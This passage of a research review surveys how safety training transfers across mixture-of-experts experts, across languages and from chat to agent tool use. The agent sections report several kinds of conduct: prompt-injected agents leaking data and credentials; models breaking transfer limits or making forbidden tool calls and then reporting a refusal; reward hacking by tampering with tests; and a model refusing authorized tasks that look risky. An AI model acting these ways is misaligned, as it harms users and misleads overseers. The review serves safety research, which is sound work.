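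Using more experts per token could even increase sharing. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) gives the example of a model that must handle three topics in three languages. If each token uses one expert, the model needs nine, one for every combination. If each token uses two smaller experts, the model needs only six, three for topics and three for languages. In the second model, training on chemistry in English would also change the expert that handles chemistry in Swahili.

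In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) came closest to a controlled test. They trained models with 270 million parameters on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. For each expert, they calculated what share of its language-specific tokens came from its most common language, then averaged over the experts. This average would be 1 if every expert handled only one language and 1/8 if every expert handled all eight equally.

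Two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much their experts specialize, depending on how training balances the experts' workloads. Balancing over a single passage forced the router to spread one language across many experts, while balancing over many passages let experts specialize and still share the work evenly. When the researchers divided the experts into smaller ones without changing the total size, the best-performing models tended to use their experts less evenly and specialize more.

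The team also trained models 35 times larger. It measured how well these models predicted text and how evenly they used their experts, but not how specialized the experts were. No known controlled study varies the total size of mixture-of-experts models and measures specialization, so the worry about scale is untested in the models where it seems most plausible.

### Refusal and the experts behind it

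Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied refusals in Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model for English and Indian languages. In a middle layer, the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests was almost the same in English as in five Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. Of the ten experts in that layer whose use best tracked harmfulness in English, five to seven were also in the top ten for each of the other languages. In the last layer, the overlap was at most two, about what chance would produce.

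Kompella and Mahajan call this separation a "candidate mechanism" for weaker refusals in Indian languages. The evidence is only suggestive, since an expert can be more active on harmful requests without helping the model refuse them. A shared expert in the last layer also contributed to refusals, so training in English could still affect other languages even where the selected experts differ. The overlap followed the same pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the researchers found no comparable shared component in that model.

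Other evidence suggests that safety training can work partly by changing the router. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained all of OLMoE's parameters so that the model would refuse harmful requests in adversarial wording. The share of harmless responses rose from between 10% and 47%, depending on the style of wording, to at least 99%. When they made the trained model process the same requests with its original routing, the share fell to between 54% and 61%. Much, but not all, of the improvement therefore depended on using different experts.

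Liang and colleagues then developed a method that retrains the experts most associated with failures and adjusts the router separately. They copied only the retrained experts, which made up 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer, into the original OLMoE, and its share of harmless responses rose from 10% to 74%. So a small set of experts can account for much of a safety improvement.

This did not make the improvement generalize reliably. The team trained OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B on one of three styles of adversarial wording at a time and tested them on the other two. The share of harmless responses rose by more than 10 percentage points in only two of the 12 comparisons, and it fell in six. Yet in OLMoE, the experts that the method selected for different styles overlapped about five times as much as expected by chance. Training on all three styles together raised the share of harmless responses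 to at least 98% for each style in both models.

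## How far safety training carries from one language to another

Safety training done only in English can change a model's behaviour in many other languages. Some kinds carry over well, such as training a model to write less toxic text. Refusal training carries over less reliably, especially to languages the model handles poorly.

### Less toxic text in 17 languages

Earlier studies had found that training a model to refuse harmful requests in English carried over poorly to other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found much better transfer when they trained models to avoid toxic text. They used 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, and a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO has the same loss as InstructGPT's reward model, −log σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), but takes the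 score from the language model itself:

*r*(A) = β log(*p*(A) / *p*₀(A)).

Here *p*(A) is the probability the model now gives to answer A, *p*₀(A) is the probability it gave before the training, and β is a constant. Lowering the loss raises the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other answer's, compared with that ratio before training.

The researchers then had each model continue toxic prompts in 17 languages, 25 times per prompt, and measured the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. In mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, that share fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. It also fell in Llama 3, from 64.2% to 20.1%, although that model had been trained mostly on English text. The continuations became somewhat less fluent.

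These models are several generations old, but the explanation for the transfer is still useful. Li and colleagues found feed-forward neurons whose input weights matched toxic prompts, and whose output weights promoted toxic words, in several languages. English training made these neurons less active, which reduced toxicity in every language that used them.

Transfer was also stronger where a model represented the two languages more similarly. The researchers measured this similarity with bilingual sentence retrieval, which checks whether a sentence's representation is closer to that of its translation than to those of other sentences. Retrieval accuracy correlated strongly with how much English training reduced toxicity in a language. Toxicity in mGPT fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, and the researchers suspect that the model had seen too little text in these languages to represent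 them similarly to English.

The study included two sizes of BLOOM, and the larger one improved less. Toxicity fell from 45.6% to 6.3% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 14.5% in the 7.1-billion-parameter one. But the team updated all of the smaller model's parameters and trained only a small set of added parameters in the larger one, less than 2% of the total. They think this probably explains the difference, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

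### What the refusal direction shows

Refusing is harder to carry over than avoiding toxic words, because the model has to recognize that a request is dangerous. To study how it does so, researchers compare its activations on harmful and harmless requests at one layer and one token position. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

**r** = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests.

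Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages and found that the directions associated with refusal in a model's activations were roughly parallel across languages. Moving the activations along the English direction changed how often the model refused in the other languages, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai had similar effects. This is good evidence that the languages share a representation that affects whether the model refuses.

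Yet the same models refused much less reliably in some languages than in others. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters failed to refuse 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to models often separating harmful from harmless requests poorly outside English, even where the direction is the same.

A small example with two-number activations shows how both can be true. Suppose the average activations in English are (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, so their difference is **r** = (2, 0). If the Swahili averages are (1.4, 5) and (1, 5), their difference is (0.4, 0), which points the same way but is a fifth as long. A harmful request in Swahili would push the model towards refusal a fifth as hard. This resembles the earlier model with separate detectors and one shared decision, in which training carried over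 poorly to a language that sent the decision a weak signal.

### Bashkir, Tajik and four African languages

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in Wang and colleagues' study. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested them on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The separation score in the table measures how cleanly harmful and harmless requests form two clusters. It is 1 for perfect clusters and about 0 for overlapping ones.

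| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |

Only the direction computed from Belarusian requests was close to parallel with the English one. When Ivanova strengthened the English direction in the model's activations, the share of requests the model failed to refuse fell to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The Belarusian direction influenced refusals in other languages nearly as well as the English one, while the Bashkir and Tajik directions had little reliable effect in any language, including their own.

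Universality is therefore a matter of degree. Belarusian may do well because it is close to Russian, which has far more text online. Tajik may benefit less from being close to Persian because it uses a different script. The study covers only one model and three new languages, so it can't separate these effects from the amount of training data or show whether a larger model would bring Bashkir closer to English.

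Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found even less sharing. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests, **s**, in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then measured how much of the English direction it contained:

retained share = (**s** · **r**) / (**r** · **r**).

This has the same form as the transfer ratio in the first-order rule, but uses differences in activations instead of gradients. In the two-number example, it is 0.8 / 4 = 20%. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the retained share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Rewriting the requests with local expressions barely changed the direction of **s**, so unnatural translations probably don't explain the result.

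Oppong and colleagues measured only activations, so a low retained share doesn't prove that a model would answer the request. In Sarvam-30B, the model for English and Indian languages, the directions nearly coincided across languages, which suggests that how well pretraining covers a language matters a great deal.

### English-only refusal training at two sizes

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran the closest test of the worry about larger models in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They took 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 that rarely refused and used DPO to teach them to refuse again. One training set had 2,889 examples in English, and another had 2,889 in each of 12 European languages. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to new harmful requests. The low-resource average covers Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian,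 Lithuanian and Latvian, which all have far more text online than Bashkir or Twi.

| Model | 8B, English | 8B, low-resource | 70B, English | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 74.7% | 59.0% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| After English-only training | 0.9% | 3.3% | 0.05% | 9.1% |
| After training in all 12 languages | 1.2% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta's released version | 0.6% | 18.5% | 3.3% | 4.4% |

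English-only training removed most harmful answers in the other languages, but it left nearly three times as many in the larger model as in the smaller one. The transfer ratio depends on how the change is measured. In percentage points, it is nearly the same for both models, about 0.76 for the smaller and 0.74 for the larger. But both models' rates of harmful answers in English came close to zero, where percentages can't fall much further. In log-odds, as in the worked example about refusal scores, the ratio is 0.65 for the smaller model and 0.34 for the larger one.

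The second ratio is imprecise because the larger model gave only about one harmful answer across 1,400 English requests. Still, the two ratios would match only if its harmful-answer rate in English were about 3.6%. So in this experiment, the larger model learned to refuse more thoroughly in English without a matching gain in other languages.

Specialization is one possible reason, but the language of the replies may be another. After English-only training, the smaller model often stopped replying in the user's language. The share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The larger model almost always replied in the user's language. Its two worst results were in Slovenian (19.8% harmful answers) and Slovak (13.5%), where the smaller model had often switched languages.

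The smaller model may therefore have learned to start an English refusal whatever the language of the request. This would be crude but effective, since an English refusal still withholds the harmful answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b behaves similarly. It refused nearly every harmful request with the same English sentence, and its rate of harmful answers was at most 2% in every language. If this explanation is right, the larger model did worse because it was better at staying in Slovenian, and English training had not taught it how to refuse in that language.

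Training in all 12 languages nearly eliminated harmful answers in the larger model, but the smaller model did slightly worse in the low-resource languages than it had after English-only training. Meta's released models also reverse the English-only result, since the larger one is much safer in the low-resource languages. Meta's training recipe could explain that as easily as size could.

The language of the training examples also mattered. In separate runs of the 8-billion-parameter model, training on Czech alone resulted in harmful answers 3.9% of the time in Polish, a related language, but 18.8% of the time in Latvian. After training on Latvian alone, the rate in English was 35%, whereas after training on English alone, the rate in Latvian was 6.2%. English was the best single language to train on, which fits the idea that the model maps other languages onto representations it built mostly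 from English.

### Training in dozens of languages

If English data aren't enough, developers can try to cover more languages cheaply by having a model translate the data, but models often refuse to translate harmful requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoided these refusals by replacing the harmful words with placeholders. A model translates the harmless template, then the pipeline fills the placeholders with harmful terms, harmless ones or terms specific to the local culture. This produced about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English requests.

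The team showed the need for such data by testing existing models on a separate set of requests in 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B gave no harmful answers to the original English requests but answered 13.7% of the translated ones harmfully. Llama-3.3-70B answered 13.0% of the English requests harmfully but 5.3% of the translated ones. A model's English score alone therefore didn't show how safe it was in other languages.

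The researchers fine-tuned four models on examples of refusals and helpful answers, then applied DPO. Of the 59 languages besides English in the test, 43 were in the training data and 16 were not. For three of the models, the average rates of harmful answers were:

| Model | Trained languages, before → after | Held-out languages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
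| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

Some held-out languages had close relatives in the training data, such as Bosnian, which is very similar to Croatian. But Basque and Georgian had none, and in Apertus the rates for both fell from 13.7% to below 2%. Training in many languages seems to teach refusal that isn't tied to particular languages. The experiment had no English-only version for comparison, so it can't show how much of this transfer came from using many languages.

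Some languages fared worse than the averages suggest. In Apertus, harmful answers in Zulu, a held-out language, fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%. In Olmo, harmful answers in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was in the training data. Olmo also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests phrased like harmful ones, while Apertus became less likely to do so. Olmo's average refusal rate for these requests outside English rose from 2.7% to 19.8%, and its rate in Swahili rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, since human reviewers agreed only 65% of the time that a supposedly harmless request was harmless.

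### Where the cost of safety falls

Safety training can also make answers to harmless questions less useful without causing a refusal. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tested this with questions that sound sensitive but are safe to answer. They compared each of four large models with a version that had lost most of its safety training, and had another model judge which answer was more helpful. They measured the loss of helpfulness in each language as the share of comparisons that the less restricted version won.

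In most of the five other languages tested, models lost more helpfulness than in English, and in many they also gained less safety. Even in Chinese, where models gained about as much safety as in English, they usually lost more helpfulness. Often, the models left out detail and practical advice rather than refusing outright. Qwen3-32B lost less helpfulness outside English, but mainly because its safeguards responded less to other languages.

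In a more controlled test of English safety data, Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B's base model on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One copy also received 20,000 English safety examples, and the other received 20,000 ordinary multilingual ones. The copy without safety data gave the more helpful answer in 57.9% of comparisons in English, but in only 41.6% on average in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai.

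When all of the safety data were in English, most of the loss of helpfulness was also in English. This suggests that the side effects of safety training, too, carry over only partly to other languages. The larger losses in other languages in the released models must then have another cause, perhaps the multilingual safety data that developers added. A win rate of 41.6% may even mean no loss at all, since two equally helpful models would each win half of the comparisons, or fewer if there were ties.

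*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), another study of 16 languages, tested a safety instruction in the prompt rather than safety training, so it doesn't measure transfer as defined here. Fukui ran simulated conversations among ten AI agents and gave some of them an instruction of about 200 tokens to refuse harmful activities and protect vulnerable people. The instruction was in English whatever language the agents spoke. As more agents received it, scores on a keyword-based index of group dysfunction fell in English but rose in Japanese, which shows that testing a safety instruction in one language isn't enough.

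### Weak understanding, missing data and divided internals

A model may be less safe in Yoruba than in English because it performs poorly in Yoruba generally, because its safety data contain no Yoruba, or because it processes the two languages with different internal parts. Only the third cause is the internal specialization that might limit alignment training in larger models. The causes are hard to separate because all three tend to occur together in languages with little text on the internet.

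Weak understanding of a language can make a model look either less safe or safer. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers to 18% of requests in English and 41% in Yoruba. It apparently understood Yoruba well enough to help but not to refuse reliably. Aya 101's rate was 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, because it understood so little Yoruba that it rarely gave a useful answer to anything.

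Refusal rates alone can exaggerate the danger. In Wang and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba. In Neuwinger and colleagues' test, it gave harmful answers to only 20% of harmful requests in that language. The two tests used different requests and judges, but some of the difference probably comes from replies that neither refused nor helped.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tries to separate some of these effects statistically. It uses 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages to estimate each model's general robustness, the difficulty of each request, the difficulty of processing each language, and any remaining gap for a particular request in a particular language. Twenty-two of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages. One reason could be that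 the models understood English attacks better.

The clearest evidence that missing safety data causes the gap comes from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which almost stopped giving harmful answers in the low-resource languages once its training included them. It must already have understood these languages fairly well, since a few thousand examples in each were enough. But this result doesn't show why the English examples had fallen short. Training directly in Slovenian would close the gap even if specialization inside the model had caused it. The benefit of more safety data is also limited. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, reports that alignment methods mainly help in languages that are well represented in pretraining.

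In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety depends on different parameters in different languages. In two 8-billion-parameter models, they identified the rows and columns of attention parameter matrices that mattered much more for harmful requests than for ordinary ones, and called each one a safety neuron. The models gave fewer harmful answers in languages that shared more safety neurons with English. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) found that safety neurons overlap more among high-resource languages than among low-resource ones.

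These correlations can't establish the cause, because models also understand the languages with more overlap better. Training experiments offer stronger evidence. When Zhang and colleagues updated only the English safety neurons, safety improved in other languages, but the training examples included translations into those languages, so the experiment didn't test transfer from English. *One Anchor for All* (2026) tests transfer more directly. Working with models that process images and text, it used only English data to train the safety neurons shared across languages, and found improvements in languages absent from the training.

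*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) similarly found that strengthening shared pathways improved safety in a language held out of training. Updating all the model's parameters worked less well on a multilingual test of harmful requests. This matches the earlier example, where training only the shared decision gave the most transfer. Incomplete transfer may partly reflect which parts of the model ordinary training changes, which developers can influence, as well as how divided the model is.

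However, the parts of a model that languages share may not be the parts where refusals are strongest. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that in Llama and Gemma, safety-related features overlapped most across languages in the middle layers, while the safety signal peaked in later layers. In Qwen, the overlap was greatest in the late layers, so the best layers to train may differ from model to model.

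### Whether the gap closes with size

Krasnodębska and colleagues' experiment is the only known comparison of English-only refusal training at different model sizes. It covers only two sizes of one model, and the smaller one switched to replying in English, which makes the result harder to interpret. More evidence exists on the safety gap between languages in released models, but developers may have given larger models more or better multilingual data.

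Some of these comparisons show a widening gap between languages. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) tested several generations of Qwen models that process images and text. Larger models gave fewer harmful answers. For example, the rate fell from 54.8% in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 38.2% in the 7-billion-parameter version. But high-resource languages benefited more than others, so a larger model could be safer in every language and still have a wider safety gap between languages.

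Results for Apertus, an open model family from Switzerland, are less consistent. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters both answered 8.5% of one set of English requests harmfully. On translations of those requests, the rate rose to 10.1% for the smaller model and 13.0% for the larger one. The larger model also had a wider gap between English and translated requests on their other set. But on a version of the first set with local cultural references, the larger model answered harmfully about half as often as the smaller one (6.0% versus 12.2%).

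*UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested how well models judge whether conversations in African languages are safe, which measures recognition of harm rather than refusal. Larger models generally did better, but the error rate still ranged from 24% in Swahili to 44% in Nyanja. The study also compared OpenAI's gpt-oss models with versions given extra training for safety classification. On material adapted to local languages, the extra training raised the 20-billion-parameter model's score from 75 to 78 out of 100 but lowered the 120-billion-parameter model's from 65 to 52.

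The researchers suggest that the larger model had overfitted to English safety patterns, which is the kind of failure that people worried about scale would expect. But the larger model did worse than the smaller one even without the extra training, so it may have been unsuited to the test for some other reason.

General ability doesn't necessarily become more even across languages as models grow, either. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) found that the gap between Qwen3.5's performance on agentic tasks in English and in ten other languages grew from 8.1 percentage points in a 35-billion-parameter version to 12.7 in a 397-billion-parameter one. This wasn't a safety test, but it gives some reason to doubt that larger models will no longer have weak understanding in some languages.

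The most encouraging evidence comes from leading commercial models. When tested on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages, models were originally much less safe in low-resource languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026 and found that the gap had largely closed. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the difference between high-resource and low-resource languages was at most one percentage point.

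Building more capable models therefore doesn't inevitably produce a large gap. But these companies publish too little about their models' sizes or safety data to show whether English training now carries over better or the developers trained in more languages. MultiJail is also an old test, and its low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, all far more widely spoken than Bashkir or Tajik. It can miss problems even in these languages. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to only 4.3% of MultiJail's requests in low-resource languages, but to 30.8% of the Bengali requests in their own test.

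## How far safety training carries from chat to code and agent work

Models that refuse harmful requests in chat often act on the same requests when they have tools. A harmful request in Swahili calls for a single reply, just as it does in English, but agent work changes the task. The model receives descriptions of tools, such as one that looks up patient records or sends a payment. When it writes a tool call, a program runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished.

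### Why agent work is a hard test

Refusal training usually pairs an openly harmful request with a refusal. But in many of the situations that agents face, the request is legitimate and the danger lies in how the model carries it out. In an example from Plaut (2026), *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, a user asks an agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't say by how much. The agent should look for the right dose or ask, but Qwen 2.5 7B picked a dose itself and overwrote the existing order.

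Warning signs can also appear late, in a tool's output rather than the user's request. Developers often reward agents in training for finishing tasks, so a model may learn that stopping to ask a question lowers its reward. By the first-order rule, this training will weaken refusals wherever its gradients conflict with those of safety training.

*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on long agent tasks. The user's requests were harmless, but one file, email or web page contained text from an attacker, which the agent encountered after more than 40 turns of ordinary work. Across 120 cases, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of the time against GPT-5.1, with the other three models in between. Sonnet never forwarded login credentials or took a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases. But Sonnet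 leaked data in 65% of the cases that tested for it, so a model's reliability can vary from one part of agent work to another.

The agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools, also affects how often attacks succeed. When Wei and colleagues moved Sonnet to a different framework, the attack success rate rose from 40.0% to 48.6%. They didn't run a matching chat test on the same models, so their results don't show how much safety the models lose when used as agents.

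### The same request with and without tools

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, measured the loss of safety directly by comparing two models with and without tools. Both models were told that no bank transfer could exceed $1,000 and that splitting a larger transfer was also against the rules. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never proposed breaking the rules. With a transfer tool, it broke them or tried to in 63% of plain requests and in 85% of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. With the tool, Mistral 7B followed the rules on plain requests but broke them in 76% of the reworded ones. Even without tools, its text responses violated the rules in up to 18% of some kinds of request.

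Leading models have the same problem. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, tools for handling sensitive data. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call but refused the request in their final message. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told the models to check that an action was authorized before calling a tool. Some of these refusals may have limited the harm, since a model could look up private records and then decline to reveal them, though in a real system the forbidden lookup would already have happened.

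*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models with tools acted on harmful requests they had refused in chat. It counted only those requests because a model that rarely refuses in chat has few refusals to lose. The researchers gave the models tools and adapted the requests to mention them. Between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests then led to an unsafe tool call. Command R's low figure is misleading because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

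A safety reminder in the instructions helped some models much more than others. It cut the rate from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B. Much of Gemma's safety training could evidently carry over to tool use, but it often didn't without the reminder.

### A repair that worked in chat

Safety training can also remove bad behaviour from chat while leaving much of it in agent work. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to reward hack in a realistic reinforcement learning setup also showed emergent misalignment.

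The team then used human feedback to give the models safety training on chat-like prompts. According to *Conditional misalignment*, this eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic ones. In the worst case, the training therefore reduced misalignment by 100% in chat but only 30% in agent work, a transfer ratio of about 0.3. Other agentic tests may have shown better transfer, but a developer who ran only chat tests would have thought the problem was fixed.

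*Conditional misalignment* found a much weaker version of this pattern in GPT-4o after the corrective training described earlier for GPT-4.1. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41%. The paper suggests that the original training on insecure code taught both a general tendency to misbehave and one tied to cues such as code, and that the chat examples mainly removed the general one.

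MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with prevention. They told the model in its training prompts that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, and this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. The method is meant to stop the model from associating reward hacking with bad behaviour in general.

In another failure, Claude models took harmful actions during simulated agent work. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of the data meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat, with no examples of tool use. This had been enough for models that people used mainly for chat. Anthropic thinks the lack of tool-use examples was largely responsible for the failure, and that Claude fell back on tendencies from pretraining.

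### Safety training on agentic tasks

If missing data are the problem, training on agentic tasks should help. Plaut tested this with 144 simulated tasks, most of them legitimate requests with hidden risks, like the metformin task. A separate model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

All 19 open-weight models Plaut tested scored poorly on safety before any further training. They typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Size made only a modest difference. With one of the two scoring models, the average safety score was 1.23 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama, 1.39 for an 8-billion one and 1.53 for a compressed 70-billion one.

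Plaut then used DPO to train four models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters to prefer safer attempts, and afterwards trained them to prefer more helpful ones. To see how much of the safety gain survived, Plaut calculated

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

Suppose a model scores 1.0 after helpfulness training only, 2.5 after safety training only, and 2.26 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Its persistence is (2.26 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0) = 0.84. The average persistence in the experiment was also 0.84. In the opposite order, only about 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain remained after later safety training.

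This result is encouraging because in chat even harmless fine-tuning can erode refusals. But Plaut couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. All the training and testing used the same kind of agentic task, so the experiment also didn't test transfer from chat.

The safer models were also less helpful. Across all training methods, the change in safety accounted for 77% of the variation in the change in helpfulness, and training for safety and helpfulness together didn't eliminate the trade-off. The training data included attempts that were both safe and helpful, such as gathering information before acting, but the models didn't reliably learn to imitate them and may have learned mostly to do less.

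### What changes inside the model

Three of the studies that compare chat with tool use looked inside the models. The closest to a test of specialization is *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026). It tested eight models on the same harmful requests in both settings, and refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower when the models had tools and instructions to use them.

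The models still represented the requests as harmful. The researchers derived a harm signal from chat requests the same way they derived the refusal direction, then used it to separate harmful from harmless requests that came with tools. It scored between 0.76 and 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

However, the two settings relied on partly different neurons. For each neuron in four late layers, the team measured how much more it added to this harm signal on harmful requests than on harmless ones, both in chat and with tools. Across the eight models, the neuron rankings in the two settings correlated at only 0.11 to 0.45. In the seven dense models, rankings from two samples of the same setting correlated at 0.96 or higher.

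The researchers then disabled the neurons that mattered more in one setting than in the other. In all seven dense models, this weakened the harm signal in that setting more than disabling the other setting's neurons did. This division fits the worry about specialization. But the researchers chose these neurons for their differences, so the test shows that some separation exists but doesn't measure how much. When they tried the same test on attention heads, they didn't consistently find a separation.

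The table compares the two sizes the team tested in each of three model families. The last column is the correlation between neuron rankings in chat and in tool use.

| Model | Refusals in chat | Refusals with tools | Fall (points) | Neuron correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 53.7% | 43.4 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 29.5% | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 9.6% | 84.4 | 0.12 |
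| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 60.7% | 28.4 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 78.0% | 15.5 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 67.3% | 27.3 | 0.24 |

The gap between chat and tool use was wider in the larger Qwen3 and Gemma models but much narrower in the larger Llama. In Qwen3 and Llama, the neuron correlation was almost the same at both sizes, so greater separation between neurons, at least by this measure, can't explain why the gap changed. Only Gemma fits the concern about specialization, with a lower correlation and a wider gap in the larger model. Gupta and colleagues found no relationship with size either. The rate of unsafe calls after a refusal in chat was 23% in their largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and 52% in Qwen3-14B.

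Much of the gap seems to arise in the step from recognizing harm to refusing. In Rodríguez and colleagues' study, the models were less likely to refuse when they had tools than in chat, even when the harm signal was equally strong. The difference was greatest for requests with a weak harm signal, which the models usually refused in chat. This resembles the earlier example of separate detectors that feed one decision, except that here the decision also depends on whether the model has tools.

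Gupta and colleagues found that the refusal signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of their five models. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma. In most of these cases, the model stopped calling tools altogether rather than making a safe call, much as Plaut's safer models became less helpful. The signal was also an imperfect measure of refusal, because removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat.

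### Unfamiliar formats, rewards for acting and missed warnings

Separate neurons are only one possible explanation for the gap. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced much of it to the format of tool descriptions, which developers usually write in JSON, a structured code format with nested fields and brackets. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 58% to 3% when it was given the full set of agent instructions and tool descriptions.

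Pan and colleagues measured how well the refusal direction from chat separated harmful from harmless requests as they changed the input. For Llama, the separation score fell from 0.93 in chat to 0.74 in the full agent setting. A chat prompt of about the same length scored 0.92, so length alone wasn't the cause. When they rewrote the tool descriptions as plain text, the score recovered to 0.89. When they kept the format but replaced the meaningful words with nonsense, it stayed low at 0.78. They found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B and Mistral 7B.

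One safeguard has the model judge a request with the tools described in plain text before it sees them in the usual format. This raised the average refusal rate of four models on harmful agent tasks from 24% to 71%. The same check with the tools in their usual format raised it to only 45%. The safeguard doesn't change any parameters, so these models already had much of the ability to refuse but didn't use it when the input looked like agent work.

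The format could have this effect because the model saw little of it in safety training, or because training on tool use taught the model to treat it as a cue to act. The second explanation fits another result from Rodríguez and colleagues, who found that refusals fell once the models could see the relevant tools, even when the prompt told them to reply in ordinary prose. This drop accounted for 35% to 88% of the total fall, depending on the model. Instructions that described the model as an agent, without showing it any tools, had little effect.

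Neither explanation rules out specialization, since an unfamiliar format might activate different neurons. Rodríguez and colleagues couldn't tell whether the difference arose in pretraining, safety training or training on tool use.

A model might also fail because it doesn't notice that safety is at stake. This is unlikely to explain most failures on openly harmful requests, because the harm signal is still there. It is a more plausible explanation for failures on tasks like the metformin request, where nothing in the wording sounds dangerous.

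*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and Huang, 2026) separated how risky a task looks from whether the agent has permission to do it. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorized actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorized tasks that looked risky. The high block rate suggests that it detected missing permission, but the low completion rate suggests that it often held back because a task looked risky, so some of its success in blocking actions may come from general caution.

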